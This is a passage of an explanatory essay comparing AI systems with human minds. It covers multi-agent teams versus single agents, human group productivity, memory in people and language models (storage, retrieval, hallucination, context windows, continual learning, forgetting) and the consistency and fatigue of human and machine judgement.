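| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | −70% |

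On average, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents, but the results varied greatly. In financial analysis, one agent can read company filings while another reads news about regulation and a third looks at operations. A single agent went through the same sources one at a time and covered them thinly. To craft a wall in Minecraft, by contrast, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and then makes the wall. Teams assigned separate agents to find the recipe and check the inventory, though the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages between them used up compute that the agents needed for planning.

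Under Amdahl's law, the steps of a task that must be done in sequence limit the speedup from adding processors. Teams of agents face the same limit, and communication adds overhead. Decentralised teams used about 3.6 times as many tokens as a single agent, centralised teams about 3.9 times, and hybrid teams over six times.

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. Their results by task fit this only loosely. Decentralised teams improved on a single agent's 63 per cent success rate in office tasks, while most teams did worse than a single agent in command-line tasks, where its success rate was 34 per cent. The software and command-line results also rest on only 20 problems per combination, so a single score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

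Kim and colleagues also found that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised ones. These figures are estimates, derived from token counts, of the extra work caused by coordination failures, not of the increase in failed tasks. The failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent, and error amplification did not significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for other factors.

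The study also leaves out much of what makes pooling attractive. Its independent teams neither voted nor had a verifier, so their poor results are not evidence against repeated attempts with a good checker. The total budget was fixed, so the study tested dividing compute rather than adding more. Someone with spare chips can give every member of a team a full budget. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes such a system. A lead agent with several helpers beat a single agent by 90 per cent on the company's internal research tasks, but multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats. On a related test of web research, the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Much of a team's benefit, at least on research, may be that it is a practical way to use more compute than fits in one context window.

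### What happens when people pool their brains?

Human groups also do much less together than the sum of what their members could do alone. In the 1880s the French engineer Max Ringelmann measured how hard men pulled, alone and in groups. Kravitz and Martin's *Ringelmann Rediscovered* (1986) reports that men pulled with 93 per cent of their individual force in pairs, 56 per cent in groups of seven and 49 per cent in groups of eight. Seven men therefore pulled as hard as 3.9 men pulling separately, and adding an eighth did not increase the total.

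Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) separated two causes of this loss in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*. They asked people in blindfolds and headphones to shout as loudly as they could. People who wrongly believed five others were shouting with them produced 74 per cent of the sound they made alone, so they were making less effort. In real groups of six, the figure was 36 per cent. The further drop came from poor co-ordination, such as people not shouting at the same moment.

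Bostrom expects identical copies with a common goal to avoid conflicts of purpose, and nobody has shown that copies of a model slack off in groups as people do. If copies neither conflict nor slack off, that would remove the first kind of loss, but Kim and colleagues' results show that the second kind remains.

In office work, the second kind of loss comes mostly from communication. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system, observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New people need training, and the number of pairs who may have to talk grows as n(n − 1)/2, from 45 pairs among 10 people to 1,225 among 50.

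A simple model shows how this produces a best team size. Let W be the total work, divided evenly among n people, and let every pair spend c on keeping in touch, shared across the team. Each person's load, and so the time to finish, is

T(n) = W/n + c(n − 1)/2

If a team splits all its work evenly, it finishes soonest with n = √(2W/c) members, where W is the work in the job itself and c is the work of keeping one pair of members in touch. If c is 1/32 of W, the fastest team has eight members and finishes about 4.3 times as fast as one person, but does nearly twice as much total work. A team of 64 takes exactly as long as one person.

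*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar curve for AI agents building web applications. Tokens per agent fell as the team grew to around eight agents, then rose, while total token use kept climbing. The model above would produce that pattern, but its minimum falls at eight only because the example uses a convenient value of c. Tokens per agent measure cost and perhaps time, so the curve doesn't show which team built the best software.

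Good organisation matters for people as well. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley and colleagues (2010) gave a range of tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. This general ability correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of the members (0.15) or that of the most intelligent member (0.19). Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions and shared speaking turns more equally.

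Later evidence gives less support to the idea that organisation matters more than talent. In three studies with 312 people, Bates and Gupta (*Smart Groups of Smart People*, 2017) found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Taking turns made no detectable difference. The two research teams used different tasks and fairly small groups, so the size of each effect in ordinary workplaces is still uncertain. Kim and colleagues likewise found that AI agents built on stronger models did better under every form of organisation, with no sign of the benefit levelling off over the range they tested.

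A large group can partly make up for its members' lack of skill, as a 1999 chess game showed. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move after reading advice from several young masters. The game was close for a long time, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. The crowd played far better than a typical member would have, but not as well as Kasparov.

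### Ten thousand agents, or one better model?

In September 2026 OpenAI announced the largest result so far from pooled AI agents. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an internal system proved that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question open for about 90 years. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that mathematicians at OpenAI directed 10,000 agents. OpenAI published a version of the proof in Lean, but TechSpot noted at the time that outside mathematicians had not yet reviewed the work.

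According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents took about 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem, including 2.7 million messages. One person talking without a break would need more than 1,200 years to say as much. If all 10,000 agents worked throughout, each produced about 41 tokens, or 30 words, a second. The scale came from the number of agents, since each was only around 12 times as fast as ordinary speech, far short of 10,000 times as fast as human thought.

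Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost of the run in the "millions of dollars". The agents also used about 170 billion tokens on other problems, including the remaining Millennium problems, which they did not solve. OpenAI did not publish a run with fewer agents, so outsiders cannot tell whether the proof needed 10,000 agents or whether a hundred would have been enough.

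A release the next month suggests that the model's quality mattered a great deal. OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to what it said was the same model and claimed solutions to at least 372, or about 9 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). An average solution took as much compute as three hours of reasoning by the company's public models. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI said nearly every paper came from one agent responding to one prompt.

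Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that people should treat the single-agent claim as unverified until others can use the model. Only 127 of the solved problems came with computer-checked proofs. Zvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI soon withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, all three of which lacked such proofs. The three-hour average also excludes the time the model spent on the roughly 3,600 problems it failed to solve.

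The Erdős problems allow a rough comparison between more attempts and a better model. Epoch AI spent another $200,000 on attempts with GPT-6 Astra, which added three solutions to the original two. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by people and AI systems by 29 October, and OpenAI's release accounted for many of them. So on these problems, changing the model seems to have achieved more than running the old one again. The better model's ability may still come from pooled compute, because developers also train models on thousands of chips at once, and every copy can use what the model learned on every later problem.

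## Do machines have perfect recall?

Bostrom lists the ability to share memories by exchanging files as one advantage of digital minds. In AI Impacts' excerpt, he imagines a billion copies of one program synchronising their databases, so that each knows everything any of them learned in the past hour.

A useful memory takes more than the file storage people usually have in mind when they credit machines with perfect recall. It takes four abilities, and a mind can have one without the others. Suppose a doctor once read that two drugs are dangerous together.

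- **Storing:** the doctor's memory still holds the exact names of the drugs.
- **Finding:** the warning comes to mind when a patient who takes one of the drugs asks for the other.
- **Using:** the doctor works out what the warning means for this patient's dose.
- **Adding:** when a patient reacts badly to a combination that no textbook mentions, the doctor remembers it next time.

A hard disk stores perfectly and does none of the rest on its own.

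### How much do people remember?

People can keep very little in mind at once. Psychologists count it in chunks, groups of items that a person treats as one. FBI, CIA and NBC contain nine letters but are only three chunks to someone who knows the abbreviations. George Miller's classic estimate was about seven chunks. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* reports that Nelson Cowan later put the limit at 4 ± 1 when people get little help from long-term memory or grouping. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment by Chen and Cowan in which people who were prevented from silently repeating words recalled about three chunks, whether each was a single word or a familiar pair. Psychologists still disagree about how to define the limit, as *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* explains, but all these estimates are tiny compared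 with a page of text.

Long-term memory is much larger. Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated that an adult remembers around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, explains one of the methods. Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, and later took tests sensitive enough to pick up even a vague memory. He compared their scores with those of people who had never met the material, to remove the effect of good guessing. He then converted the difference into bits and divided by the time spent studying. The rate was close to two bits a second for every kind of material. At that rate, a person would take in about 3 billion bits over 70 years of 16-hour days, before any forgetting.

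*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) reports that Landauer's other methods gave the same order of magnitude. One method multiplied the number of words that Stanford students knew by the 30 to 50 bits that each word requires. The paper's own estimate for everything an adult knows about how English works is 12.5 million bits, nearly all for word meanings.

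These figures measure what people can show they remember, which may be far less than the brain holds. Counting synapses gives an estimate of at least 10¹³ bits, ten thousand times Landauer's figure. Landauer also left out physical skills, such as riding a bicycle.

People partly reconstruct what they remember. In a common experiment, people study a list such as "bed, tired, wake" and later say that it included "sleep". *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes* reports that such false memories are frequent and often confident and vivid. Later information can also change a memory. People who saw a stop sign at an accident scene and then answered a question that mentioned a yield sign often reported seeing a yield sign. According to *Time in mind*, researchers have not settled whether the false detail destroys the original memory or only makes it harder to find.

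A few people can recall what happened on almost any day since their childhood. Researchers call this highly superior autobiographical memory, and where they can check the details, these people are right 97 per cent of the time. Patihis, Frenda and colleagues (2013), in *False memories in highly superior autobiographical memory individuals*, tested whether they were immune to false memories. They compared 20 of them with 38 other people of similar age and sex:

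| | Exceptional memory | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised words that were on the list | 77% | 65% |
| "Recognised" related words that were not | 70% | 71% |
| False details accepted after a misleading story, out of 6 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Claimed to have seen film of a plane crash that nobody filmed | 20% | 29% |

Only the differences in the first and third rows were statistically significant, and in the third row the exceptional group made more mistakes. This group also had average scores on most ordinary laboratory tests of memory, so their advantage is real but narrow, and their memory does not work like a recording.

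### What do the weights hold?

A language model that answers without looking anything up relies on its weights. To measure how much these can store, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random strings. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can only get better at predicting them by memorising them. If a dataset has N strings of S tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of V tokens, then the number of bits memorised is

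M = N × S × log₂V − L

where L is the number of bits needed to write down the dataset with the trained model's help. The researchers used strings of 64 tokens and a vocabulary of 2,048, so each string contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As they added strings, M rose and then stopped rising. One model with 6.9 million weights levelled off at 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 strings. Across all the models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised it only slightly.

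By that figure, Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, could store about 250 billion bits, or 250 times Landauer's estimate for a person. The comparison is rough because it extends a result from models with at most 20 million weights to a model thousands of times larger. The limit also depends on the test. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and got about 0.8 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits per weight, from models that learned invented facts. Even at 0.8 bits per weight, Llama 3 70B could store more than 50 times Landauer's estimate.

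That is still far too little for a model to store its training text. Llama 3 70B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which leaves 0.017 bits of storage per token. The best compression methods need two or three bits per token, so the model could hold less than 1 per cent of the text word for word. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues found that models trained on enough ordinary text, with the duplicates removed, were no better at completing passages they had seen than unseen ones.

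Language models can, however, memorise text that appears many times in their training data. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers got Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reproduce about 96 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word. Hardly anyone could do that from memory. But machines usually need many repetitions to memorise something, whereas a person can remember surprising news after hearing it once. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion weights, and 100 passes through the data, to memorise every fact in Wikidata, the database behind many of Wikipedia's fact boxes.

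A model can also have trouble retrieving a fact stored in its weights. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity child from the parent's name only 33 per cent of the time. A database that stored the pair once could answer both questions.

### Invented answers

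When a model fails to retrieve a fact, it may make one up. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 difficult questions that models must answer without tools. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, about 53 per cent. When it didn't give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one 88 per cent of the time instead of declining to answer, so roughly 41 per cent of all its responses were false. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released three months later, was only slightly more accurate, but when it didn't give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one only about 50 per cent of the time.

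OpenAI published a similar comparison in 2025 alongside *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues). On a set of short factual questions, its o4-mini model was right 24 per cent of the time and wrong 75 per cent. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right 22 per cent of the time but wrong only 26 per cent, because it declined to answer the rest. The two models recalled about the same number of facts, so the difference in their error rates came mostly from how often they guessed.

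Kalai and colleagues blame invented answers on the way developers score models. If a wrong answer and a blank both earn nothing, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore one that leaves blanks. If a wrong answer loses one point, the same guess earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points on average. Penalising wrong answers would therefore reduce invention without adding knowledge. For example, it would not help a model recall an obscure person's birthday that appeared once in its training data, since no pattern in other people's birthdays reveals it.

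### Why does a longer text make models less accurate?

A language model's context window is a much sharper memory than its weights. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, calculated in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Llama 3 70B stores about 35 million times as much information per token of text in its window as per token of training text. He compared the weights to a hazy recollection of something read long ago and the window to working memory. The window takes up a lot of hardware memory. At about 320 kilobytes per token, a window of 128,000 tokens needs 42 gigabytes, or about half the fast memory of an H100 chip.

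Context windows have nevertheless grown very large. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' memory, lists a window of 400,000 tokens, or about 300,000 English words, for OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Some other models accept a million tokens. Nobody can remember even one book word for word after a single reading, so machines are far better than people at storing text this way.

Finding the right part of the text is harder, especially when the wording changes. The usual test hides a sentence in a long document and asks a question that shares words with it. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) removed the shared words. The document might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might ask which character has been to Dresden, so answering requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden. All 13 models accepted at least 128,000 tokens, but with documents of 32,000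 tokens, 11 scored less than half as well as they had with short ones. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99 per cent to 70.

Part of the reason may lie in how models search their windows. A mechanism called attention gives every token a share of a fixed total. If one relevant token has a score s above n irrelevant ones, its share in a simple case is

eˢ / (eˢ + n)

With s = 7, the relevant token gets 52 per cent of the attention among 1,000 others, but only 1 per cent among 100,000. Real models combine many attention units and can learn a larger s, so this is a tendency and not a fixed limit.

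Even when a model can find the right passage, a long input can make it worse at solving the problem. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on mathematics, programming and questions about text. The researchers padded each problem to make it longer and checked that the models could still recite the relevant parts exactly. Performance still fell by between 14 and 85 per cent, and it fell even when the padding was only blank space. One remedy was to have the model copy out the relevant evidence before solving the problem, much as people make notes, which turned a long problem into a short one.

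Newer models have improved quickly, at least at finding text in a long input. One test, MRCR, fills a conversation with nearly identical requests, such as several for a poem on the same subject, and then asks for an exact copy of one particular reply. With eight similar requests in a million tokens, Anthropic reported 18.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and 76 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 the following February. A person who had read that much text once would have almost no chance of reproducing the right reply. However, the test involves little reasoning, so it does not show that models have overcome the problem Du and colleagues found.

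### A perfect library still needs a librarian

Files and databases come closest to perfect recall. They keep everything exactly, hold far more than any context window, and can serve every copy of a model at once. But a model can use a stored document only after something has found it and put it into the window.

Search gets harder as the collection grows. Suppose ten documents in a million are relevant. A search that finds all ten, and wrongly picks one in a thousand of the others, returns about 1,010 documents, of which about 1 per cent are relevant. The model must then pick out the relevant ones in its context window, where so much irrelevant text makes it less accurate.

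Many systems search by meaning. They turn each document and each question into a list of numbers, which acts like a position in space, and return the documents nearest the question. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller and colleagues, 2025) shows that some searches cannot work this way. In the simplest case, documents A, B and C lie in that order along a line. Wherever the question falls, its two nearest documents include B, so no question can retrieve just A and C. Using more numbers per document makes more combinations of documents retrievable, but never all of them once the collection is large enough.

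Weller and colleagues then tested leading systems on 50,000 short descriptions of what people like, with questions such as "Who likes quokkas?" The systems found less than 20 per cent of the right descriptions in their first 100 results, while an old method that only matches words found over 90 per cent. Matching words would fail on the question about Dresden, though, so a good search needs more than one method and a way to choose between them.

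### Why doesn't a deployed model learn from its work?

People learn from their work without trying to, but a language model normally does not, because answering a question doesn't change its weights. Changing them takes a separate training process. Burnell and colleagues observe that many current systems learn only during training or within the context window. Whatever a model works out in its context window is lost when that context ends, unless somebody has saved it.

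Developers could keep training a model while people use it, but they have several reasons not to. The same weights serve millions of people, so something the model learned from one customer's documents might appear in an answer to another. Users can also teach a model bad habits, as they did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016. And safety test results apply only to the weights that the developer tested, which further training would change.

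New training also damages old knowledge, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Each weight helps store many facts, so changing weights to add one fact can damage others. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), researchers at Meta taught a model new facts and then retested it on older general knowledge. After ordinary training, its score on the old questions fell by 89 per cent. When they gave the model a large bank of memory slots and changed only the few most relevant to the new facts, the score fell by 11 per cent and the model learned just as much.

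GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), the paper's most striking result. The questions would be easy for a colleague to answer. Examples are what was discussed yesterday, and how to format a balance sheet to a standard agreed earlier in the week. The paper defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides cognition into ten abilities worth 10 points each. GPT-4 scored 27 points in total and GPT-5 scored 57. Both models scored 4 out of 10 for retrieving stored knowledge, with none of the 4 points available for avoiding invented answers.

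Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and document search as workarounds that hide the gap. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, agrees, and doubts that a system that cannot retain anything between sessions should earn a high total score for its other abilities. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes averages in which strengths elsewhere cannot make up for one very low score.

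But the zero depends on what counts as part of the system. By October 2025, ChatGPT could already save notes about its users and draw on their earlier conversations. Burnell and colleagues would test a system with its built-in tools and measure only how well it keeps track of information over time. This approach is better for predicting what a system can do at work. A person who writes everything in a diary and always finds the right page can tell you what happened yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues have a stronger case about skills, because some of what people learn from practice is hard to write down.

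Written notes have substantially improved models' performance. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) let GPT-4o keep notes while it worked through puzzles that require combining four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o discovered that a short program could solve them, saved the program and reused it. Its success rate rose from about 10 per cent to 99 per cent with no change to its weights. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) describes a system that sorts a model's memories into facts, experiences and opinions. In a test run by the system's developers, it raised a small open model's accuracy on questions about long chat histories from 39 per cent, with the whole history in the context window, to about 84 per cent. Copies of a model can also share such notes, just as Bostrom imagined, provided that each copy finds the right note and applies it properly.

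Learning by updating a model's weights has progressed more slowly. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) had a model write its own study notes on a passage and then train on them. This raised the share of questions it could answer without seeing the passage from 33 to 47 per cent, but it gradually forgot earlier passages as it studied new ones. Cursor, a programming tool, is one commercial success. Its makers said in September 2025 that they retrained its code-suggestion model several times a day, based on which suggestions programmers accepted. A new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Cursor's task is unusually easy to learn from because the model gets clear feedback within seconds, hundreds of millions of times a day.

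### Is it better to forget?

Some researchers think that perfect recall would be a handicap. In *The Persistence and Transience of Memory* (2017), the neuroscientists Blake Richards and Paul Frankland argue that the purpose of memory is to help animals make good decisions, not to preserve the past. Forgetting helps by removing outdated information and by stopping an animal from relying too much on the details of single events. For example, someone bitten by a brown dog in a park on a Tuesday should remember to be careful with strange dogs, but remembering the day of the week adds nothing and could mislead them.

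Karpathy made a similar argument about AI in the same interview. He said that people's poor memory for exact text helps them by forcing them to look for general patterns, while language models are hindered by everything they have memorised. He would like to remove much of that knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" that can think and look up facts.

In *The Mind of a Mnemonist* (1968), the psychologist Alexander Luria described a man who fits this account, Solomon Shereshevsky, who could repeat long tables of numbers years after seeing them. Luria once gave him a table whose rows ran 1234, 2345, 3456 and so on. Shereshevsky memorised it as a picture, digit by digit, and didn't notice the pattern. But the problem was how he studied the table. Remembering the digits would have done him no harm if he had also noticed the rule.

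People with exceptional autobiographical memory are a better test, because they don't use memory techniques. If a large memory prevented generalisation, they should be less likely to falsely remember the word "sleep" after studying a list of related words, since that mistake comes from grasping what the words have in common. Patihis and colleagues found that they made the mistake just as often as other people, and recognised more of the words they had studied. This group apparently kept the general idea along with more of the details, though the sample was only 20 people. *Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs* argues that the mechanisms behind such mistakes also help people to gain knowledge.

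A remarkable memory does not seem to bring much advantage in thinking either. Daviddi, Orwig and colleagues (2022) report no creative benefit from it in *Individuals with highly superior autobiographical memory do not show enhanced creative thinking*. It can also be a burden. The first person researchers studied with this ability described her remembering as "non-stop, uncontrollable and totally exhausting", according to *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*. Talbot, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Inhibitory Control Processes in Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, suggest that others with the ability avoid this because they are unusually good at keeping unwanted memories out of mind. If so, they need to control which memories come up but don't need to delete any.

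A model may start to generalise because it runs out of room to memorise, but it does not have to be small for this to happen. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary text memorised individual passages until its capacity was full, and only then began to generalise. One explanation is that a model without room for every passage has to save space by storing what the passages have in common. Developers can fill a model's capacity by giving it more text as well as by making it smaller. They have mostly used more text and larger models, and the larger models generalise better.

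A model can even generalise after memorising all its training examples. *Grokking* (Power and colleagues, 2022) trained small networks on part of a table of sums in clock-style arithmetic, where numbers wrap round after reaching a maximum. The networks soon memorised every example but failed on the rest of the table. After training for up to a thousand times longer, they suddenly got the rest right as well. Shrinking the weights slightly throughout training helped, because it discourages memorisation and favours a simple rule. This mild form of forgetting supports Richards and Frankland's second point, although the networks always had room for the whole table.

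Some generalisation also needs memorised details. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), Vitaly Feldman proves that when many categories have only one or two examples, the most accurate learner has to memorise those examples. For example, if a bird guide has only one picture of a rare species, a reader who dismisses it as an accident of the data will misidentify the bird. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later found that removing memorised examples from the training data made picture-recognition programs less accurate on new pictures.

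How much forgetting matters depends on the task. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a model that keeps adjusting its weights as it reads, instead of holding the whole text in its window. Over 128,000 tokens, it predicted the next word as well as a comparable model with a full window, but it was much worse at finding a specific string hidden in the text. Losing details made little difference to following the text, but it would matter to someone looking for a phone number.

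Karpathy's proposal therefore supports a large memory, as long as it is outside the weights. DeepMind tried an early version in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2022). A model that could look up passages in a database of 2 trillion tokens performed about as well as GPT-3, which had 25 times as many weights. The evidence counts against memorizing instead of learning the rule, and against recalling everything at once, but not against storing a great deal.

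Richards and Frankland's point about outdated information applies to every kind of memory. Burnell and colleagues list forgetting among the abilities a general AI should have, and define it as removing information that is outdated, wrong or irrelevant. A database can do this more precisely than a brain, by marking an old record as replaced while keeping it as history, but a person or program still has to notice that the record is out of date.

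## Do machines perform at their best every time?

People do not always perform as well as they can. They get tired and bored, and they sometimes answer the same question differently for no reason they could name. Bostrom's list of machine advantages, which AI Impacts reproduces, includes freedom from fatigue.

Sotala writes that even a human mind copied into software could have this advantage. Someone could save the mind while it was rested and motivated, run a copy until it began to tire, then delete that copy and start a new one from the saved version. He adds that designers of an artificial general intelligence might not need to build boredom into it.

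The claim is that a machine can hold whatever level it reaches all day and in every copy, whereas a person reaches their own best only occasionally. It combines three properties that a system can have separately:

- **Freedom from fatigue:** performance does not fall as the hours go by.
- **Sameness of output:** the same input gets the same answer every time.
- **Absence of error:** the answers are right.

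Freedom from fatigue, consistency, and accuracy are separate properties, and a machine can have some without the others. A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too high does not tire and is perfectly consistent, but every reading is wrong. A die does not tire either, but its rolls are unpredictable. How much a machine gains over people depends on which of these properties it has and how badly people lack them.

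### How much do experts disagree?

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein collect evidence that professional judgements vary far more than professionals expect. They asked an insurance company's underwriters to set premiums for the same realistic cases, each working alone. The company's executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent. The median difference was 55 per cent, as when one underwriter sets a premium of $9,500 and another $16,700. For the employees who valued claims, the median was 43 per cent.

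Their main legal example is a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges proposed sentences for 16 hypothetical defendants. All the judges agreed on whether to imprison the defendant in only three cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges chosen at random would differ by an average of 3.8 years on the same defendant. Some judges were harsher than others overall, and judges also differed in which defendants they treated harshly. These two kinds of disagreement contributed about equally to the variation in sentences. The judges read only short summaries, so the figures may not match those in real courtrooms.

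Experts disagree with themselves too. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore and colleagues, 2015), 115 pathologists each diagnosed 60 cases from slides. Their diagnoses matched those of an expert panel 75 per cent of the time overall, with 96 per cent agreement for invasive cancer but only 48 per cent for atypia, an abnormality that falls short of cancer. When 49 of the pathologists saw the same slides again at least nine months later, they repeated their own diagnosis for 92 per cent of the invasive cancers but only 53 per cent of the atypia cases, slightly above the 48 per cent agreement with the panel.

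In a smaller study, seven professional software developers estimated how long various tasks would take. Without telling them, the researchers included some tasks twice, weeks apart. A developer's two estimates for the same task differed by an average of 71 per cent.

Kahneman and his co-authors use a standard formula to show what such variation costs. If bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors around that average, then

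mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a valuer's estimates of house prices are £10,000 too high on average, with a standard deviation of £20,000. In units of £1,000, the mean squared error is 10² + 20² = 500. A machine with the same bias but no noise would have a mean squared error of 100, which is four-fifths lower, even if it used no information about houses that the valuer lacked.

A machine can gain from consistency even if it learns only by copying people. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) lists noise as one of five ways this can happen. If people give different answers to a question and a model learns to give their average answer, the individual errors largely cancel out. In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each of 29 clinicians' diagnoses. Most of the formulas were slightly more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because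 a formula always gives the same diagnosis for the same data. But averaging doesn't remove bias, so a model that learned from valuers who all overestimate by £10,000 would overestimate by the same amount.

### What does fatigue do to people?

The classic experiment on attention is Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), which grew out of concern about wartime radar operators. People watched a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps, one a second. Twelve times every half hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped twice the usual distance, and the watcher had to press a key. They missed 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half hour, 26 per cent in the second and 28 per cent in the fourth, so most of the decline came within the first hour. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not show this decline.

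The evidence on long shifts is mixed for more complicated work, such as hospital care. Landrigan and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned junior doctors in intensive care to a traditional schedule, with shifts of 24 hours or more, or to one with shorter shifts. Doctors made 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100 on the one with shorter shifts. In a larger trial in six children's intensive care units, published in 2020, Landrigan and another team found the opposite. There were 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the schedule without 24-hour shifts and 79 on the schedule with them.

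This was probably because the shorter shifts in the second trial left each doctor with more patients. The difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for workload. Hospitals can reduce fatigue only by employing more people or giving each one more to do, and at every change of shift, patients pass to someone who knows them less well. A machine that does not tire avoids that trade-off.

The most famous study of tired decision-makers is weaker evidence than either of these trials. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli judges, mostly on parole. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65 per cent at the start of each session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65 per cent after a meal break. Many people concluded that hunger makes judges less likely to grant parole.

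Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied the same year that the order of the cases was not random. The boards tried to hear all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and usually heard prisoners without lawyers last. Prisoners without lawyers succeeded 15 per cent of the time, and those with lawyers 35 per cent. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they allowed for legal representation. But Andreas Glöckner showed in 2016 that judges could produce much of it by planning their time. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case shortly before lunch will mostly hear quick refusals then. A fall from 65 per cent to almost nothing is also implausibly large for an effect of hunger, and the study is best left out of the case for machines.

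### Why can one prompt get two answers?

A language model's weights do not change with use, so its thousandth answer of the day comes from the same model as its first. The model therefore does not tire in the ordinary sense, but its answers may still differ.

Most of the variation is deliberate. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, and a sampling program turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

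pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is a setting called temperature. With two possible tokens that score 2 and 1, the better one has a probability of 73 per cent at T = 1 and 88 per cent at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the program always picks the highest-scoring token. Developers usually leave some randomness in because it makes the writing more varied. One different token early on can send the rest of an answer in another direction.

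Even at zero temperature, the same prompt can get different answers. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition matters. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while subtracting first gives 0.1. A company's servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the chips add numbers. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

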